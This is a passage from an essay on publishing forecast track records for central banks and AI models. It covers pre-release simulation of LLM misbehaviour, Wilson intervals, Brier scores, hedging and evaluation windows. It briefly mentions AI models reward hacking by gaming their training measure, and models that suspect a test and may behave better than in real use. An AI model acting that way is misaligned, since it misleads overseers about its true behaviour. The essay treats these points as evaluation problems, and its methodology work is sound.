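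*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour for earlier OpenAI models. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had the new one write the next answer. An AI grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these answers, and the counts became the forecast. After release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at the real rates, although they had updated their method after the model's release.

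| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Predicted the direction of large changes | 12 of 13 |
| Same check, using OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts | 7 of 13 |
| More accurate than assuming no change (GPT-5.4) | 11 of 20 categories |
| Largest miss (GPT-5.4) | Forecast 1.7 per 100,000 answers, actual 35.2 |

Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same. They did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

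The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model games the measure used to train it. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues mostly report errors as factors like this, which don't show whether a forecast was too high or too low. The direction matters in a safety forecast because a developer who expects too little misbehaviour may release a model without enough protection.

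Williams and colleagues suggest putting forecasts and later checks of their accuracy in system cards. The next card could then include a line such as "For our last model, we forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and found 35.2." Readers could use it to judge how much to trust the new forecast, much as they can with the Bank of England's evaluation.

Outsiders can do part of this work. OpenAI's alignment blog describes a similar test with about 100,000 public conversations from the WildChat dataset. If a model misbehaves in 0.003% of its answers, a sample of this size will contain three cases on average and has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Williams and colleagues found the public chats less informative than private ones but still useful. However, outsiders need the company's figures to check a forecast against actual use.

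A good record on common misbehaviour is also weak evidence about rare disasters. OpenAI itself considers traditional tests better for rare, severe risks.

### A confidence statement with its record

Suppose an AI system answers a question and adds: "90% confident; 18 of the last 20 such answers were right." The record matches the stated confidence exactly, but 20 answers are few. A common formula for the 95% interval around a proportion, known as the Wilson interval, is

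(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share right, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96. With p = 0.9 and n = 20, it gives (0.996 ± 0.163) / 1.192, or about 70% to 97%. The simpler textbook formula would give 77% to 103%, which is impossible. Longer records with the same share of right answers give much narrower intervals:

| Record | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
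| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% |
| 1,800 of 2,000 | 89% to 91% |

A reader who would get 80% of such questions right on their own can't tell from "90% confident" alone whether anyone has checked the number. If the AI is as overconfident as the models in the calibration study mentioned earlier, the reader might do just as well without it.

An overall figure such as "right 75% of the time" could be worse for this reader, who would then have reason to ignore the AI on every question, including those where it is usually right. The statement with the record gives the reader a reason to follow this particular answer, but the evidence is weak. A system that is right 80% of the time would get at least 18 out of 20 about one time in five. The AI's answers are also more likely to be wrong when they conflict with the reader's own, as in the visual-puzzle experiment, and the record of 18 out of 20 doesn't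 account for that.

An AI's confidence statement depends on what counts as "right". Suppose an AI answers 95% of questions correctly on a single try, but answers every slight rewording correctly for only 80% of them. Its failure rate is 5% by the first standard and 20% by the second. Someone who asks a question once needs the first figure, while a company that uses the AI for the same task every day needs the second.

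Error rates can also vary by type of question. If most of this AI's wrong answers were about images, a user who never uploads images would learn more from a separate error rate for text questions.

### Correcting false impressions without causing new ones

The best reason to publish a forecaster's record is that people otherwise have to guess how accurate the forecaster is. Households in Bulutay's study underrated the ECB's accuracy, while participants in Jones and colleagues' study readily followed an AI they knew nothing about. A developer can also check answers for users who never find out whether the answers were right. Evaluation can improve the forecasts too. The Bank of England, for example, has changed how it models energy prices, although it could have done this without publishing its errors.

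A forecaster who publishes a bad record risks headlines such as Eastern Eye's *Bank of England admits years of 'repeatedly wrong' inflation forecasts*. In its own summary, the Bank describes its forecasts since 2022 as "repeatedly too low", which is more useful because readers then know which way to adjust the next forecast.

Readers might still overreact to recent misses, given the recency bias in McMahon and Rholes's experiment. But a run of misses in one direction can be a good reason for readers to change their minds. According to *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2026), the Bank's growing errors in the same direction contained enough information to estimate how the trend in inflation had changed. Hiding the latest errors would take this information away from readers. Showing those errors and their direction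 next to an average over a longer period seems a better way to limit overreaction, though it may not be enough.

Some forecasters err in the same direction for much longer. The Bank of England has overpredicted unemployment since 2015, so unless it has corrected the problem, readers have some reason to expect unemployment to be lower than it next forecasts.

Readers can't always correct a new forecast by the full size of an old miss, though. Suppose a forecaster expected an AI model to score 30% on a test and it scored 90%. Adding the same 60 points to a new forecast of 50% would give 110%, which is impossible. On the log-odds scale used earlier, the miss was about 3.0. Adding that to the new forecast would raise it from 50% to 95%, but a single miss is far too little evidence for such a large correction. If other forecasters missed for the same reason, such as an unexpected breakthrough,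 their errors add less evidence than the same number of independent errors would.

### Choosing the window

A publisher can make its record look better by choosing which years to include. The Bank of England could truthfully have reported a typical inflation error of 0.6 percentage points by ending its evaluation in 2019. Instead, it published all three figures, along with its data and code, so that others can test different periods.

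The Office for Budget Responsibility made a more debatable choice when it evaluated its five-year-ahead forecast for 2024–25, using its central scenario from July 2020 instead of its official forecast from March 2020. It explains that the July scenario is more meaningful to evaluate because it made the March forecast before anyone understood the scale of the pandemic.

Leaving out the March forecast is sensible if the aim is to improve the forecasters' models. But readers who want to know how far off a five-year forecast can be should see it, because a shock may make a new forecast obsolete in the same way. The Office finished its March 2026 forecast just before a conflict in the Middle East pushed up energy prices. If it leaves out every forecast that a shock soon made obsolete, its forecasts will look more accurate than they were for the people who used them.

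Publishers can reduce this problem by setting the window before they know the results and reporting any exception next to the figure it replaces. However, a fixed rule won't suit every reader. The Federal Reserve's 20-year average, for example, is hard to manipulate but can be out of date.

### Hedging

Forecasters who know that readers will score them may try to protect their record. For example, the developer of the hypothetical AI in the first calibration table could make it state a cautious 72.5% for all 200 claims.

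A scoring rule can discourage this. The Brier score for a claim is

(stated confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. A system that thinks a claim has a 70% chance of being right gets the best expected score by saying 70%. Here are the average scores for the same 200 claims under three policies:

| Stated confidence | Average Brier score |
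|---|---|
| 60%, 80% and 95%, as in the earlier table | 0.206 |
| 72.5% for every claim | 0.199 |
| 60%, 70% and 80%, matching the actual accuracy | 0.193 |

Accurate confidence does best here, followed by hedging and then overconfidence. The differences are small, and with only 200 claims, chance could reverse the order. Few readers would know how to interpret a Brier score, so it is more useful to evaluators than to people who see it next to an answer.

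A system can also keep a good record by answering only easy questions, so the record should include how many questions it declined. Comparing numerical forecasts with a simple rule such as "no change" reveals hedging, because a forecaster who always stays close to the rule can't do much better than it. It is unclear how much hedging a public record would cause, because researchers controlled the forecasts in nearly all the experiments described earlier.

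### New versions and new conditions

Developers replace AI models so often that a new version may have no record when people start using it. The old version's record is a reasonable first estimate, but it can be badly wrong. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked.

A developer can use an old version's record by counting it as a small number of answers from the new version. Suppose the old version was right 90% of the time and the developer counts this as 20 answers, 18 of them right. If the new version then gets 12 of its first 20 answers right, the combined estimate is (18 + 12) / 40, or 75%. The weight of 20 is a judgement, and should be lower after a major redesign than after a small update. Readers should also see the new version's 12 out of 20 separately, because the combined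 figure could hide a sudden decline.

The same problem affects institutions that change their methods gradually. The Bank of England warns that some of its evaluation results may no longer represent its current forecasting ability.

Even a record for the right version may come from unrealistic tests. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks. The rate was 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The comparison between the models therefore seems more reliable than either model's absolute rate.

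Developers have no record of real use before they release a model, so the first figure has to come from tests. They can label it as a test result and replace it when they have checked enough real answers. Those answers need to be a fair sample. If users mostly report errors, the record will look too bad, and if developers check only answers that are easy to verify, it will probably look too good.

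### Which elements to show

The elements of a displayed record differ in how much experimental support they have:

| Element | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|
| Confidence level | Experiments support it when confidence tracks accuracy; a displayed table of accuracy by confidence is an inference |
| Type of case | Some experimental support |
| Time window | Experiments show that the timing of errors affects reliance; the benefit of stating the window is an inference |
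| Comparison with other forecasters | Tested for a central bank, with no clear added effect |
| Model version | Inference |
| Number of cases | Inference |

Confidence level and type of case are the strongest candidates to show next to an answer, because they differ from one answer to the next. Behzad and colleagues' experiment supports showing either. Gor and colleagues found that teams in the quiz tournaments muted their AI teammates up to 30% more on topics where the AIs were weak, such as music, so experienced users do notice such differences. Stringham and colleagues' teaching experiment is less encouraging, because it didn't improve people's accuracy.

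Comparisons may be more useful to someone choosing between systems than to someone judging a single answer. McMahon and Rholes tested a comparison between a central bank and its peers, while the Bank of England's comparison is with simple models. Knowing that a forecaster can't beat a forecast of "no change" might affect readers more than knowing that it did slightly better than its competitors.

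These experiments don't directly support including the model version and number of cases, but leaving them out could mislead people. Readers need the version to tell whether "18 of the last 20" describes a system that no longer exists, and without the number of cases, "90% right" looks equally reliable whether it comes from 20 answers or 2,000.

Each extra detail also means that each figure is based on fewer cases. If a developer divides 2,000 checked answers evenly among five subjects, four confidence levels and two versions, each group contains only 50. If 45 of those 50 are right, the 95% interval for accuracy is about 79% to 96%. The developer could show the record for a broader group until the narrow one is large enough, as long as the statement identifies the group: "90% confident; 180 of this version's last 200 answers at this level were right, across all subjects."
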